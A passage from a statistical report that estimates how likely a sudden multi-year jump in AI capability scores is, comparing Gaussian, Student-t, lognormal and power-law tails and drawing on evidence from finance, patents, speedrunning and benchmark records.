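| Gaussian, SD treated as known | 10^−437 | 10^−1795 | 10^−7284 |
| Gaussian, SD estimated from 12 steps | 7 × 10^−14 | 3 × 10^−17 | 1 × 10^−20 |
| Student-t shocks, 7 degrees of freedom | 1.1 × 10^−10 | 8 × 10^−13 | 6 × 10^−15 |
| Student-t shocks, 5 degrees of freedom | 1.5 × 10^−8 | 4.3 × 10^−10 | 1.3 × 10^−11 |
| Student-t shocks, 4 degrees of freedom | 1.9 × 10^−7 | 1.1 × 10^−8 | 6.7 × 10^−10 |
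| Student-t shocks, 3 degrees of freedom | 2.4 × 10^−6 | 2.8 × 10^−7 | 3.5 × 10^−8 |

With 6.9 records a year, Student-t noise with 3 degrees of freedom would put the chance of a five-year jump at about 1 in 61,000 per year, or 1 in 6,100 per decade. That estimate is still very small, but a person could meaningfully disagree with it, and it is much less sensitive to the inputs. Raising the SD by a fifth multiplies the chance by 1.7, and switching between the three noise models moves the chance per record only between 0.9 and 3.5 in a million.

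Even a small doubt about the Gaussian changes the answer. Someone who gives 99% probability to the Gaussian and 1% to a Student-t with 3 degrees of freedom should put the probability of a five-year jump at 2.4 × 10^−8 per record, all of which comes from the Student-t. The answer also changes when the alternative looks much like a bell curve. A Student-t with 30 degrees of freedom is almost indistinguishable from a Gaussian on a graph, yet the five-year probability is about 10^−29.

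### Why twelve steps barely constrain the degrees of freedom

The standard method for estimating ν is maximum likelihood, which chooses the ν, centre and scale that together make the observed data most probable. *Robust Regression with Student's T* (Ng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares this method with a version that corrects for having estimated the centre and scale, and with Bayesian methods, which combine the data with a prior distribution over ν.

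All of these methods have trouble with small samples, because heavy and light tails differ mainly in rare events. The next table compares a Gaussian with a Student-t that has 3 degrees of freedom and the same SD.

| Distance above the mean | Gaussian | Student-t, 3 degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|
| 1 SD | 16% | 9% |
| 2 SDs | 2.3% | 2.0% |
| 3 SDs | 0.13% | 0.7% |
| 4 SDs | 0.003% | 0.3% |
| 10 SDs | 8 × 10^−24 | 2 × 10^−4 |

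The Gaussian and Student-t distributions give nearly equal odds of a value more than 2 SDs above the average. At 1 SD the Student-t gives lower odds, because more of its values lie close to the centre. The two differ clearly only at 3 or 4 SDs. Under the Student-t, about one record in 320 would be more than 4 SDs above the average. At 6.9 records a year, the average wait for such a record would be 47 years.

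Sometimes the likelihood keeps rising as ν grows, and the best fit is the Gaussian. Ng and colleagues describe a check for this from earlier work by Fonseca and colleagues. The forecaster fits a Gaussian, divides each of the n residuals by the SD to get z, and adds up (z² − 1)². If the sum is below 2n, a finite estimate of ν may not exist. For the twelve ECI steps, the sum is 41.7, above the limit of 24, which is some sign of a heavy tail. That sign disappears without o1's step, because the sum falls to 8.2, below the new limit of 22.

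It also disappears if the model accounts for waiting times. o1 arrived 96 days after o1-mini, one of the longest gaps in the series, so in the calendar-time random walk its step is only 0.9 SDs above what the model predicts. The sum for all twelve steps is then 9.7, well below 24. The evidence for heavy tails in this sample is therefore a single step, and it depends on ignoring how long that step took. Even with o1 included and waiting times ignored, the data are only about twice as probable under a Student-t with 3 degrees of freedom as under the best Gaussian.

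Much larger samples can leave ν uncertain too. To get favourable conditions for their main simulations, Ng and colleagues used 300 observations when the true value was 2, but 2,500 when it was 5 and 4,500 when it was 10. *Bayesian Estimation of the Degrees of Freedom Parameter of the Student-t Distribution* (2021) reports a test with 1,000 observations and a true value of 100, in which most of the posterior stayed closer to the prior's average of 5 than to 100. Choosing a prior that adds little information is also hard. *On posterior propriety for the Student-t linear regression model under Jeffreys priors* (2013) shows that one standard choice doesn't yield a valid probability distribution. Earlier researchers had noticed that, in samples of 30, that prior's 95% intervals for ν contained the true value far too rarely.

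### What robust statistics and finance can add

Statisticians who use the Student-t to protect a trend line from outliers can fix ν in advance when the sample is small, and this often works well. In one simulation by Ng and colleagues, with 21 observations and a true ν of 2, fixing ν at 3 gave slightly more accurate trend coefficients than fixing it at 2. Their corrected likelihood method, which estimates ν, performed almost as well as the best fixed values, so they see less need for the old advice to fix it.

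Both approaches work for finding the trend because a trend line depends little on the exact value of ν. They can still be useless for estimating the odds of a jump, which depend heavily on ν. Moving from 3 to 4 degrees of freedom makes a five-year jump about 13 times less likely and a twenty-year jump about 52 times less likely.

Financial researchers have enough data to observe tails directly. In *Inverse Cubic Law for the Distribution of Stock Price Variations*, Gopikrishnan, Meyer and colleagues studied five-minute price changes for the 1,000 largest companies on three US stock markets in 1994 and 1995. They found, from about 40 million data points, that the tails followed a power law from 2 to 100 SDs, with an exponent of 3.1 for gains and 2.84 for losses. A Student-t with about 3 degrees of freedom has such a tail. *Precision measurement of the return distribution property of the Chinese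 stock market* (2022) uses one with 3.14 degrees of freedom to describe one-minute changes in a Chinese stock index.

The choice of 3 degrees of freedom in the jump calculation comes from this pattern, but financial researchers dispute how general it is. *Financial Return Distributions* (2021) cites many assets with other exponents or no power-law tail, and concludes that the pattern isn't a law. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) surveys estimates between 2 and 5 and notes that they are imprecise, partly because successive returns are not independent. *Empirical Distributions of Log-Returns* argues that a stretched exponential, which eventually falls faster than any power law, can imitate one over any limited range. It accepts that the most extreme daily returns may have an exponent of 3, but says this isn't very useful if such returns occur once a century or less.

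Still, the financial evidence is a strong objection to Dowd and colleagues' claim that heavy tails were irrelevant to Goldman Sachs's losses. They argued that adding a hundred orders of magnitude to the probability would make no practical difference. But replacing the Gaussian with a Student-t with 3 degrees of freedom and the same SD adds more than 130 orders of magnitude to the probability of a 25-SD loss, raising it to 1.4 × 10^−5 a day, or about once in 295 years of trading. Several such losses in a row would still be very improbable if the days were independent.

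### Arguments for the Gaussian

The best argument for Gaussian noise is the central limit theorem, which says that the sum of many small independent effects is approximately Gaussian if they have finite variance and none dominates. A new AI model's gain is plausibly such a sum, with contributions from more computing power, better data and many separate training improvements.

However, the theorem covers only the centre of the distribution. Bouchaud and Potters show in *Theory of Financial Risk* that, for well-behaved symmetric contributions, the centre extends to a given distance only if the number of contributions is much larger than the fourth power of that distance in SDs. At 44.7 SDs, that means many more than 4 million independent contributions to a single model. If the contributions are skewed, the sixth power applies, and the threshold rises to 8 billion.

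The Gaussian approximation is worse when the contributions are heavy-tailed. Bouchaud and Potters find that for the sum of a million draws from a Student-t with 3 degrees of freedom, the Gaussian is acceptable only up to 3 or 4 SDs. Beyond that, the sum is large mainly because one draw is enormous. By their formula, if each step were the sum of 100 such draws, the chance of a five-year jump would be 2.4 × 10^−7, only ten times lower than if each step were a single draw. The central limit theorem is a good reason to expect ordinary steps to look Gaussian, but it is almost no help in estimating the chance of a 45-SD jump.

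Another argument for the Gaussian is that it needs only a mean and an SD, and a dozen data points can't support much more. Bouchaud and Potters also note that the Gaussian has the highest entropy of all distributions with a given variance, so it adds the least information beyond that variance. But the forecaster doesn't know the variance. Accounting for that uncertainty alone, while keeping everything else Gaussian, raises the probability from 10^−437 to 7 × 10^−14.

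### Arguments for heavy-tailed shocks

Technical progress may consist of many routine improvements and an occasional discovery of a different kind. A single Gaussian fitted to mostly routine steps would then describe the routine improvements but not the discoveries. Farmer and Lafond's check for heavy tails can't rule this out because it provides little evidence about single jumps.

Heavy tails can also arise when every shock is Gaussian but the SD changes over time. Bouchaud and Potters show that mixing Gaussians with different SDs always produces positive excess kurtosis, a measure of how much extreme values contribute compared with a Gaussian. The formula is

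κ = 3 × (average of σ⁴ / (average of σ²)² − 1).

Suppose nine steps in ten have an SD of 1 point and one in ten has an SD of 3. The average of σ² is 1.8 and the average of σ⁴ is 9, so κ is about 5.3, compared with 0 for a Gaussian. Changing volatility is well established in financial markets. Turbulent days cluster, which also helps explain several extreme losses in a row. In AI, the SD might rise when developers adopt a new method and fall as they refine it.

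The mixture is exactly a Student-t when σ² is proportional to the inverse of a chi-squared variable. The mathematics is the same as for an estimated SD, but here the SD itself varies instead of being fixed but unknown.

Other patterns of changing volatility produce much lighter tails. If the SD of each step followed the positive half of a Gaussian, the mixture would have a roughly exponential tail, and a five-year jump would have a probability of about 2 × 10^−21. That is far higher than the simple Gaussian's 10^−437, but about 10^15 times lower than the probability under a Student-t with 3 degrees of freedom. So changing volatility is a good reason to reject the simple Gaussian, but doesn't by itself justify a power-law tail.

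Like the Gaussian, the Student-t wrongly allows negative steps. With 3 degrees of freedom, about 5% of steps would be negative, and a step that lowers the record by 67 points would be as likely as one that raises it by 71. A distribution for steps between records should cover only positive values, but that constraint does not determine the shape of the upper tail.

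## Lognormal jump sizes

A quantity is lognormal if its logarithm has a Gaussian distribution. Only positive numbers have logarithms, so a lognormal distribution of steps rules out the negative steps that Gaussian and Student-t distributions wrongly allow. It is also skewed, with many small values and a few very large ones. But "lognormal" can describe either the level of performance or the size of each step, and the probabilities of a five-year jump on the ECI under these two readings differ by more than 400 orders of magnitude.

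### Lognormal performance and lognormal steps

Farmer and Lafond assume Gaussian shocks to the logarithm of a technology's cost, which makes the cost itself lognormal. They forecast the median cost because the mean of a lognormal also depends on the variance, which they would have to estimate. The odds of a jump are the same whether calculated from the cost or its logarithm, because a cost falls below a given value exactly when its logarithm falls below the logarithm of that value. For solar modules, the chance of five years of progress in one year is about 0.4% either way.

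The ECI already behaves like a logarithm because, under its formula, each extra point multiplies a model's odds of success on a given benchmark (the share it solves divided by the share it doesn't) by a fixed factor. If the index has Gaussian noise, those odds are lognormal, but a 71-point step has a probability of 10^−437.

Under the other reading, the logarithm of each step's size in points is Gaussian, so an 18-point step is as unusual relative to a 6-point step as a 6-point step is relative to a 2-point step. This gives a much heavier tail, and the report uses this version from here on.

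### Steps as products

A lognormal step could arise if its size were the product of many independent factors. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

ln X = ln m₁ + ln m₂ + … + ln mₙ.

With enough comparable factors, the central limit theorem makes the sum roughly Gaussian, so X is roughly lognormal.

In 1957 the physicist William Shockley used this idea to explain why a few researchers publish far more than their colleagues. According to the blog post *William Shockley on what makes a person who publishes a lot*, he found that the numbers of papers and patents per researcher were lognormally distributed. He suggested that publishing requires clearing eight hurdles, from thinking of a good problem to persisting with revisions, and that output is proportional to the product of the chances of clearing each. Someone 50% better than average at all eight would produce about 26 times (1.5^8)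 as much as the average researcher. Readers of the post suggested another explanation, that early success attracts resources that make later success easier.

The gain from a new AI model might work in a similar way. It could depend on how good the main idea is, how well it works at full scale and how much computing power the developer uses, and a failure in any of these would spoil the result. Moderate improvements in several factors could then combine to produce a very large step. For example, a five-year jump is about 44 times the median step of the lognormal fitted below, but eight equal factors would produce it if each were about 60% above its usual value.

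However, many improvements in AI multiply on a different scale, such as the computing power needed for a given result. If one method halves that requirement and another halves it again, the developer needs a quarter as much. Those gains add on a logarithmic scale. If index points also follow such a scale, the contributions to a step add up, and the central limit theorem again gives a Gaussian. Lognormal steps require factors that multiply the number of points gained, and nobody has shown that AI improvements do this.

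The contributions can still be very unequal. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88% of its reconstructed gains in training efficiency, measured on a log scale, to two changes. One was the switch from LSTMs, an older type of neural network, to the transformers behind today's language models. The other was a better split of computing power between model size and training data. Most of the other innovations it tested had small effects. This makes skewed step sizes more plausible, but the two large gains grew with computing power, so developers didn't get the full benefit in a single release.

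Even if steps are products, the lognormal may fail far out in the tail. Frisch and Sornette (1997), in *Extreme deviations and applications*, show that a product of a limited number of factors is generally lognormal only near its peak. For a broad class of distributions, the tail of a product of n factors is approximately

P(X) ≈ [p(X^(1/n))]^n,

where p is the density of one factor and P is the density of the product. An extreme product typically occurs when all the factors are large together, so its probability depends on the tail of each factor. Suppose there are eight factors and none can exceed 1.5 times its usual value. The largest possible step would then be about 42 points, and a five-year jump would be impossible, even though ordinary steps might look lognormal.

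### Evidence from the profits of innovation

In *The Size Distribution of Profits from Innovation* (1996), the economist F. M. Scherer examined how unequal the rewards from innovation are, using data on university patent royalties, profits from new drugs and returns on high-technology start-ups. The results were closer to a lognormal than to a Pareto distribution, which is a power law.

Scherer, Harhoff and Kukies (2000), in *Uncertainty and the size distribution of rewards from innovation*, extended this work to eight datasets and found that a lognormal usually fitted best. The largest patent dataset covered 772 German inventions, valued through surveys and interviews. It excluded patents that their owners had let lapse before full term. Scherer and Harhoff (2000) report in *Technology Policy for a World of Skew-Distributed Outcomes* that the top 10% of cases captured 48% to 93% of total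 returns across the samples. Schankerman's study of French patents from 1969 to 1982 also found that a lognormal fitted better than the alternatives in all four fields examined, according to the summary in *Apportioning value in patent portfolio license and sale agreements*.

Scherer and colleagues also tested whether repeated multiplication could produce such inequality. They followed 110 high-technology companies that went public between 1983 and 1986. By the end of 1995, $1,000 invested in Adobe Systems had become $77,565, while the same investment in each of five randomly chosen companies mostly stayed below $2,000. The researchers then simulated 100 companies whose values changed by a random percentage each month, with the same volatility as the real shares. After ten years, the top tenth of the simulated companies held 67% of the total value, close to the 62% for the real companies.

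The match was worse among the most valuable companies, where the real distribution had a heavier tail than the simulated one. A more detailed model, with races between inventors, imitation and obsolescence, also failed to reproduce the extreme inequality among patents. *Analysis and application of multiplicative stochastic process with a sample-dependent lower bound* (2022) notes that the main part of a dataset often follows a lognormal while the tail departs from it. In the paper's example, which uses cost data, the departure begins about 2.5 SDs above the mean on the logarithmic scale. A five-year ECI jump is 4.35 SDs above the mean on that scale.

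These studies also measured financial returns rather than technical progress. A modest improvement in a huge market can earn more than a major invention in a small one. Scherer and colleagues concluded from their simulations that profit opportunities were probably skewed, so some of the inequality in rewards may come from differences in market size. Their data are good evidence that a few innovations earn most of the money, but only weak evidence about the size of steps on a capability index.

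### The lognormal calculation

If ln X has mean μ and standard deviation σ, the density of X for positive x is

f(x) = 1 / (xσ√(2π)) × e^(−(ln x − μ)² / (2σ²)).

The tail probability needs only the Gaussian formula, applied to logarithms:

P(X ≥ T) = P(Z ≥ (ln T − μ) / σ),

where Z is a standard Gaussian. The logarithms of the twelve ECI steps have a mean of 0.485 and an SD of 0.868. The median of the fitted lognormal is e^0.485, or 1.6 points. For a five-year jump, ln 70.91 is 4.261, so the distance is (4.261 − 0.485) / 0.868, or 4.35 SDs. The ten-year and twenty-year thresholds lie 5.15 and 5.94 SDs out. The probabilities per record are about 6.9 × 10^−6, 1.3 × 10^−7 and 1.4 × 10^−9. With 6.9 records a year, a five-year jump would have a chance of about 1 in 21,000 per year.

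The curve is reasonable near the observed data. It gives a 24% chance of a step above 3 points, compared with an observed share of 17%, and a 7% chance of one above 6, compared with 8%. It fits small steps less well, because it predicts that half of all steps will be below 1.6 points and only four of the twelve observed steps are.

Doubling the threshold always adds ln 2 / σ, or 0.80 SDs, to the distance. Because the Gaussian tail gets steeper further out, each doubling reduces the probability by a larger factor than the last. Going from five to ten years divides it by 52, and going from ten to twenty divides it by 96. With a Student-t with 3 degrees of freedom, each doubling divides it by only about 8. The lognormal gives a five-year jump about three times the probability that the Student-t does, but gives a ten-year jump about half and a twenty-year jump about a twenty-fifth. The curves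 cross at about 7.7 years, or 110 points, so which distribution gives the higher odds depends on the size of the jump.

### Sensitivity to the smallest steps

The result depends strongly on the log SD. The first three rows of the table keep the log mean at 0.485 and treat the SD as known. The last row uses a Student-t distribution with 11 degrees of freedom on the log scale to account for estimating both the mean and the SD from twelve steps.

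| Log SD | Five years | Ten years | Twenty years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 3.4 × 10^−8 | 8.6 × 10^−11 | 8.2 × 10^−14 |
| 0.868 | 6.9 × 10^−6 | 1.3 × 10^−7 | 1.4 × 10^−9 |
| 1.1 | 3.0 × 10^−4 | 2.4 × 10^−5 | 1.3 × 10^−6 |
| Estimated from twelve steps | 7.7 × 10^−4 | 2.2 × 10^−4 | 6.8 × 10^−5 |

Raising the log SD from 0.7 to 1.1 makes a five-year jump almost 9,000 times more likely. Both values are compatible with the data, because the log SD's 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.6 to 1.5. Allowing for this uncertainty gives a five-year jump a chance of about 0.5% per year, or 5% per decade. But the distribution behind the last row implies that the expected size of the next step is infinite, which is a good reason not to trust it far beyond the data.

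The smallest steps, GPT-5 Pro's gain of 0.29 points and o3-pro's of 0.45, account for 56% of the total squared deviation from the log mean, while o1's gain of 6.03 accounts for 21%. On a logarithmic scale, 0.29 is further below the median than 6.03 is above it. The lognormal fit is symmetric on that scale, so very small steps raise the estimated chance of very large ones.

Epoch AI gives GPT-5 Pro a 90% interval from 148.88 to 152.47 points, compared with GPT-5's fixed score of 150. GPT-5 Pro's true gain over GPT-5 could therefore be several times larger than the estimated 0.29 points, or it might not be a record at all. If GPT-5 Pro had scored 150.05 instead of 150.29, its step would shrink to 0.05 points, the next step would grow to 3.01, and the log SD would rise to 1.25. This slightly lower score would make the estimated chance of a five-year jump about 130 times higher.

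Leaving out both Pro models instead reduces the five-year probability to 5.9 × 10^−10, about 12,000 times lower than before, because the steps before and after each of them merge, giving ten steps with a log SD of 0.57. Under the Student-t with 3 degrees of freedom, the same change reduces the probability only from 2.4 to 2.0 in a million.

A forecaster can reduce the influence of small steps by choosing the lognormal that matches the average and SD of the twelve steps in points. The usual fit to the logarithms implies an SD of 2.5 points, well above the observed 1.54. Matching the observed average and SD gives a log SD of 0.64 and a five-year probability of 4 × 10^−9. The lognormal then falls below the Student-t at about 1.1 years instead of 7.7, so it gives the lower probability at all three thresholds.

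## Power-law jump sizes

The lognormal estimate depended heavily on the two smallest steps in the sample, which carry little information about breakthroughs. A forecaster can avoid this problem by fitting a curve to the large steps alone. The usual choice is a power law:

P(X ≥ x) = s × (x / u)^(−a), for x ≥ u.

Here u is the threshold at which the power law begins, s is the share of steps that reach it, and a is the tail exponent. A smaller exponent means a heavier tail. Many researchers quote the exponent of the density instead, which is larger by 1, but the figures below are all tail exponents.

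### Scale invariance and infinite averages

Doubling x divides the tail probability by 2^a, whatever the starting point. With an exponent of 3, one in eight steps above 3 points also exceeds 6 points, and one in eight jumps of at least five years is worth at least ten. This property is called scale invariance, and *Scale-free identity* (2024) describes it in terms of a curve that keeps its shape when x is rescaled. Gaussian, exponential and lognormal tails don't have it, because they get steeper further out. Under the Gaussian, a step that passed the five-year threshold would almost certainly exceed it only slightly. Under a power law, the average size of the steps beyond a threshold is a/(a − 1) times the threshold, so with an exponent of 3, jumps of at least five years would be worth 7.5 years on average.

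That formula fails when the exponent is 1 or less, because the mean is then infinite. At 2 or less, the variance and SD are infinite. Any real sample still has a finite average. *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* explains that this average may be fairly small in most samples but must occasionally be huge. Similarly, if the exponent is between 1 and 2, the SD of a sample tends to keep growing as data are added. Calling a 71-point step a 45-SD event would then mean little, because the distribution would have no finite SD to measure it against.

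### Why extreme value theory fits only the tail

The central limit theorem describes sums of many values. Extreme value theory has a comparable result for values above a high threshold. For nearly all the distributions in common use, the amount by which a value exceeds the threshold approximately follows a generalized Pareto distribution, and the approximation improves as the threshold rises. If y is the excess over the threshold u, then

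P(X − u ≥ y, given X ≥ u) = (1 + ξy/β)^(−1/ξ).

The scale β sets the typical size of the excess, and the shape ξ sets the kind of tail. A positive ξ gives a power-law tail with exponent 1/ξ. As ξ approaches zero, the formula becomes the exponential e^(−y/β). A negative ξ gives a tail that ends at a maximum value, β/|ξ| above the threshold.

This result lets a forecaster ignore the shape of the distribution for ordinary steps. A curve fitted to all twelve steps also has to match the small ones, so it may match the large ones badly. The drawback is that a high threshold leaves few data points, while the theorem applies poorly at a low one. With only twelve steps, any threshold has at least one of these problems.

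### Fitting the twelve steps

The fit below assumes a pure power law above the threshold.

1. Choose a threshold. At 2 points, seven of the twelve steps remain: 2.01, 2.33, 2.43, 2.49, 2.77, 3.16 and 6.03. The share s is 7/12.
2. Apply the Hill estimator. For each of the k remaining steps, take the logarithm of its ratio to the threshold, and divide k by the sum of those logarithms: a = k / Σ ln(xᵢ/u). The sum is 2.458, so the exponent is 7/2.458, or 2.85.
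3. Attach a standard error, which is approximately a/√k. Here it is 2.85/√7, or 1.08.
4. Extrapolate. The five-year threshold of 70.91 points is 35.5 times the 2-point threshold. Raising 35.5 to the power −2.85 and multiplying by 7/12 gives 2.3 × 10^−5 per record.

Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, note that the Hill estimator gives the maximum-likelihood estimate of a power law's tail exponent. They warn against the older method of fitting a straight line to a histogram on logarithmic axes. On 10,000 simulated values with a true tail exponent of 1.5, versions of that method gave exponents as low as 0.2.

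With 6.9 records a year, the chance of a five-year jump is about 1 in 6,400 per year under the central estimate. The table shows how much this chance depends on the exponent.

| Exponent | Five years | Ten years | Twenty years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.77 (one standard error lower) | 1.0 × 10^−3 | 3.1 × 10^−4 | 9.0 × 10^−5 |
| 2.85 (central estimate) | 2.3 × 10^−5 | 3.1 × 10^−6 | 4.4 × 10^−7 |
| 3.92 (one standard error higher) | 4.8 × 10^−7 | 3.2 × 10^−8 | 2.1 × 10^−9 |
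| Averaged over possible exponents | 1.1 × 10^−3 | 5.1 × 10^−4 | 2.6 × 10^−4 |

Varying the exponent by one standard error in either direction gives annual probabilities of a five-year jump from 0.7% to about 1 in 300,000, a factor of about 2,200. A 95% interval for the exponent runs from 1.14 to 5.3, which corresponds to probabilities per record from 1% to about 3 in a billion.

The last row averages over the exponents, weighting each by how well it explains the seven steps, starting from a prior that treats equal ratios of the exponent as equally likely. The average is close to the figure for an exponent of 1.77 because the probability rises much more when the exponent falls than it drops when the exponent rises. About 40% of the five-year average comes from exponents below 1. These have only 1.3% of the weight and imply an infinite expected step, so the last row deserves as much suspicion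 as the similar row for the lognormal.

The Hill estimator also tends to overestimate the exponent in small samples. With k steps above a fixed threshold, the average estimate is k/(k − 1) times the true exponent. Correcting for this lowers the estimated exponent to 2.44 and raises the five-year probability to 9.6 × 10^−5.

The power law's central exponent is close to the 3 degrees of freedom used earlier for the Student-t, so the two tails fall at nearly the same rate. The power law still makes a five-year jump about nine times more likely because its tail starts higher. It puts 7/12 of the probability above 2 points and declines from there, whereas the Student-t was scaled to match the SD of all twelve steps.

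### Moving the threshold or removing one step

No theory says that the power law should begin at 2 points. The next table repeats the fit for other thresholds.

| Threshold (points) | Steps above it | Exponent | Five years | Twenty years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 1.11 | 6.7 × 10^−3 | 1.4 × 10^−3 |
| 1.5 | 8 | 1.69 | 9.9 × 10^−4 | 9.6 × 10^−5 |
| 2 | 7 | 2.85 | 2.3 × 10^−5 | 4.4 × 10^−7 |
| 2.3 | 6 | 3.72 | 1.5 × 10^−6 | 8.5 × 10^−9 |
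| 2.5 | 3 | 2.46 | 6.6 × 10^−5 | 2.2 × 10^−6 |
| 3 | 2 | 2.67 | 3.6 × 10^−5 | 9.0 × 10^−7 |

The five-year probability varies by a factor of more than 4,000 across the rows. The lowest threshold is easy to reject because a power law starting at 1 point predicts that about four of the nine steps above it will exceed 2 points, but seven do. The other thresholds are harder to choose between.

A common automatic method picks the threshold that minimises the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest gap between the observed and fitted cumulative distributions. For the twelve steps, that threshold is 1.96 points, which gives an exponent of 3.1 and a five-year probability of 1.1 × 10^−5. In *A practical recipe to fit discrete power-law distributions*, Corral, Deluca and Ferrer-i-Cancho (2012) point out that the procedure built on this method can reject a power law even for data simulated from one,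 and they propose a simpler criterion.

The largest step affects the estimate even more than the usual choices of threshold do. o1's gain of 6.03 points accounts for 45% of the sum of logarithms. Without it, the exponent rises to 4.43 and the five-year probability falls to 7.5 × 10^−8, about 300 times lower. It is just as easy to defend adding o1-mini's gain of 6.64 points, which the sample excludes. That lowers the exponent to 2.19 and raises the probability to 2.5 × 10^−4. The estimates with one large step removed and with one added therefore differ by a factor of more than 3,000.

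The small steps, by contrast, have almost no influence on the power-law estimate. Lowering GPT-5 Pro's score to 150.05 raises it only by a factor of 1.4, whereas the same change raised the lognormal estimate about 130-fold. A forecaster who finds it absurd that a tiny step should change the odds of a breakthrough has a good reason to prefer the tail fit, although that fit depends on one or two large steps.

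All of these figures assume a power-law tail. Estimating ξ by fitting the generalized Pareto distribution to the seven excesses over 2 points is a weak test of that assumption. The best fit is ξ = 0.30, which corresponds to an exponent of 3.4 and a probability of 7 × 10^−6 for a five-year jump. But the standard error of ξ is about 0.5, so ξ could be zero or negative. With ξ at zero, the probability is about 6 × 10^−30, and a sufficiently negative ξ makes a five-year jump impossible.

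### Evidence from patents

Seven steps are too few to determine an exponent, so a forecaster might borrow one from research on innovation. In *The size distribution of innovations revisited*, Silverberg and Verspagen (2004) looked for power-law tails in several measures of a patented invention's importance: citations from the European and US patent offices, citations of patents on CT scanners, patent valuations from the Netherlands and the UK, and Harvard University's licence revenues. The distributions looked lognormal overall, but they argue that the tails are heavier than a lognormal's. Tail exponents were 3 to 5 for citations and about 0.7 for financial returns.

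The probability of a five-year jump depends heavily on the exponent. In a power law starting at 2 points, exponents from 3 to 5 give a probability between 1.3 × 10^−5 and 1.0 × 10^−8 per record. An exponent of 0.7 gives 4.8% per record, or about 29% per year. The ECI steps are evidence against such a heavy tail. If the exponent were 0.7, the seven steps above 2 points would all be 6.03 points or smaller only about 1.3% of the time.

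Financial returns are also a poor guide to technical progress, because they depend on market size. Researchers disagree about the shape of the tail even for returns. *Exploring the Tail of Patented Invention Value Distributions* (1997) compared three distributions on German patents that their owners had kept for the full term, and the lognormal fitted the high-value tail better than the Pareto. Citations avoid the problem of market size, but a much-cited work attracts more citations partly because people already cite it, so the tail may reflect citation habits rather than the sizes of advances.

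### Evidence from speedruns and AI benchmarks

Erdil and Sevilla (2023), in *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, studied something closer to the ECI records. Speedrunning means finishing a video game as fast as possible, and its players keep detailed lists of world records. Erdil and Sevilla analysed 1,731 records in 25 categories, then applied a similar model to 1,552 improvements on 435 AI benchmarks, from data ending in November 2021. For the benchmarks, the model is

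log(improvement from record t to record t + 1) = α + β log t + ε.

The improvement is the fall in the log-odds of an error, α and β are constants, and ε is Gaussian noise. In the model, each benchmark has its own α, drawn from a common distribution, so data from the other benchmarks help estimate α for a benchmark with only three or four records.

The power law describes how the typical improvement shrinks as records accumulate. With the estimated β of −0.57, the tenth improvement on a benchmark is typically about 27% as large as the first. Improvement sizes vary lognormally around that trend, so the "power law" in the paper's title is not evidence that jump sizes follow a power-law distribution. Erdil and Sevilla tested the model by predicting the last improvement on each of 254 benchmarks. The model's average error was 16.9%, compared with 24.0% for predicting no improvement. A version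 in which improvements shrink exponentially had an error of 17.3%, and they concluded that the data couldn't distinguish between the two models.

The scatter, which has a log SD of about 1.08, is still useful for estimating jumps. Erdil and Sevilla infer from it that about one in 50 improvements should be ten times as large as recent ones. They call sudden large improvements unlikely but say that the model can't rule them out. Because the ECI is built on the log odds of benchmark scores, its steps can be compared fairly directly with these improvements. Combining their log SD with the median of the lognormal fitted to the ECI steps, 1.6 points, gives a five-year jump a probability of 2.3 × 10^−4 per record, about 33 times the lognormal estimate from the ECI steps alone.

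That figure is probably too high, since scores on a single benchmark fluctuate more than an index that combines many. It also extrapolates well beyond the range that Erdil and Sevilla checked. About 2% of their model's errors were larger than a factor of 7.4, as a lognormal predicts, but a five-year jump is 44 times the fitted median. The model also leaves out what they call trend breaks, when progress in a speedrun suddenly switches from slow to fast. Only a few of the 25 categories had one, and none clearly had two, so Erdil and Sevilla had too little data to model the breaks.

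Erdil and Sevilla also consider one possible explanation for large steps. In it, developers try ideas at a constant rate, each idea's quality is a random draw from one fixed distribution, and a record is the best draw so far. Each record is then harder to beat than the last, and the waits between records should grow by a factor of about e, or 2.7, each time. Erdil and Sevilla found no such pattern in speedruns or benchmarks. The ECI records don't fit it either, because the average wait fell from 65 days over the first six steps to 41 over the last six. The explanation could still hold if developers try ideas at an ever faster rate, but Erdil and Sevilla object that with a free choice of rate and distribution, it could fit any series of records.

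### How lumpy is innovation?

The economist Robin Hanson thinks AI progress is unlikely to come in unusually large lumps. He points to research finding that most of the value of innovation in general usually comes from many small innovations. He would also expect AI citations to be lumpier than those in other fields if AI research were much lumpier. But after dividing each paper's citations by the average for its field and year, researchers found nearly the same distribution in most disciplines.

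In AI Impacts' 2019 *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson gives the example of locomotives. Their best speed or energy efficiency over time doesn't form a perfectly smooth curve, but the biggest jumps are a small part of the total gain. He accepts that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, was a lump in progress, but one in line with about 70 years of computer innovation. He thinks one very large advance shouldn't much change estimates of the overall distribution, just as one huge terrorist attack or earthquake shouldn't, though two in a row would be stronger evidence.

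Hanson notes that citations might depend only on how an advance ranks within its field, though he considers this unlikely. This would weaken the citation argument, because the distribution of ranks is always the same, and a field with a few enormous advances would have the same citation pattern as a field with none. Value may also be less evenly spread than he suggests, judging by the very unequal returns that Scherer and Harhoff found. A reader of his post gave the example of the first nuclear bomb, where many small improvements each added nothing to the explosive yield but together raised it from zero to 22 kilotons.

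Even if Hanson is right that small innovations supply most of the value, the sizes of very large steps can still follow a power law. In the long run, five-year jumps would account for about 0.1% of all progress with an exponent of 2.85 and about 6% with an exponent of 1.77. Small steps supply most of the progress in both cases, yet the chance of a five-year jump differs by a factor of almost 50. Hanson's evidence is a good reason to reject exponents near or below 1, but it can't distinguish between the exponents that matter most for this calculation.

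### A worked precedent: the odds of another 9/11

*Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events* (Clauset and Woodard, 2013) addresses a similar problem with far more data. It estimates how likely it was that at least one attack as deadly as the New York attack of 11 September 2001, which killed 2,749 people, would happen between 1968 and 2007. The database contained 13,274 deadly attacks. Clauset and Woodard removed the New York attack so that it wouldn't influence the estimate of its own probability. The deadliest remaining attack killed about 500 people.

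They fitted only the tail, meaning events with at least ten deaths. The fitted power law had an exponent of 1.4, with a standard error of 0.1. To allow for uncertainty, they drew 10,000 new samples at random from the data, refitted the curve to each and averaged the resulting probabilities. They repeated the procedure with lognormal and stretched exponential tails, which both eventually fall faster than any power law.

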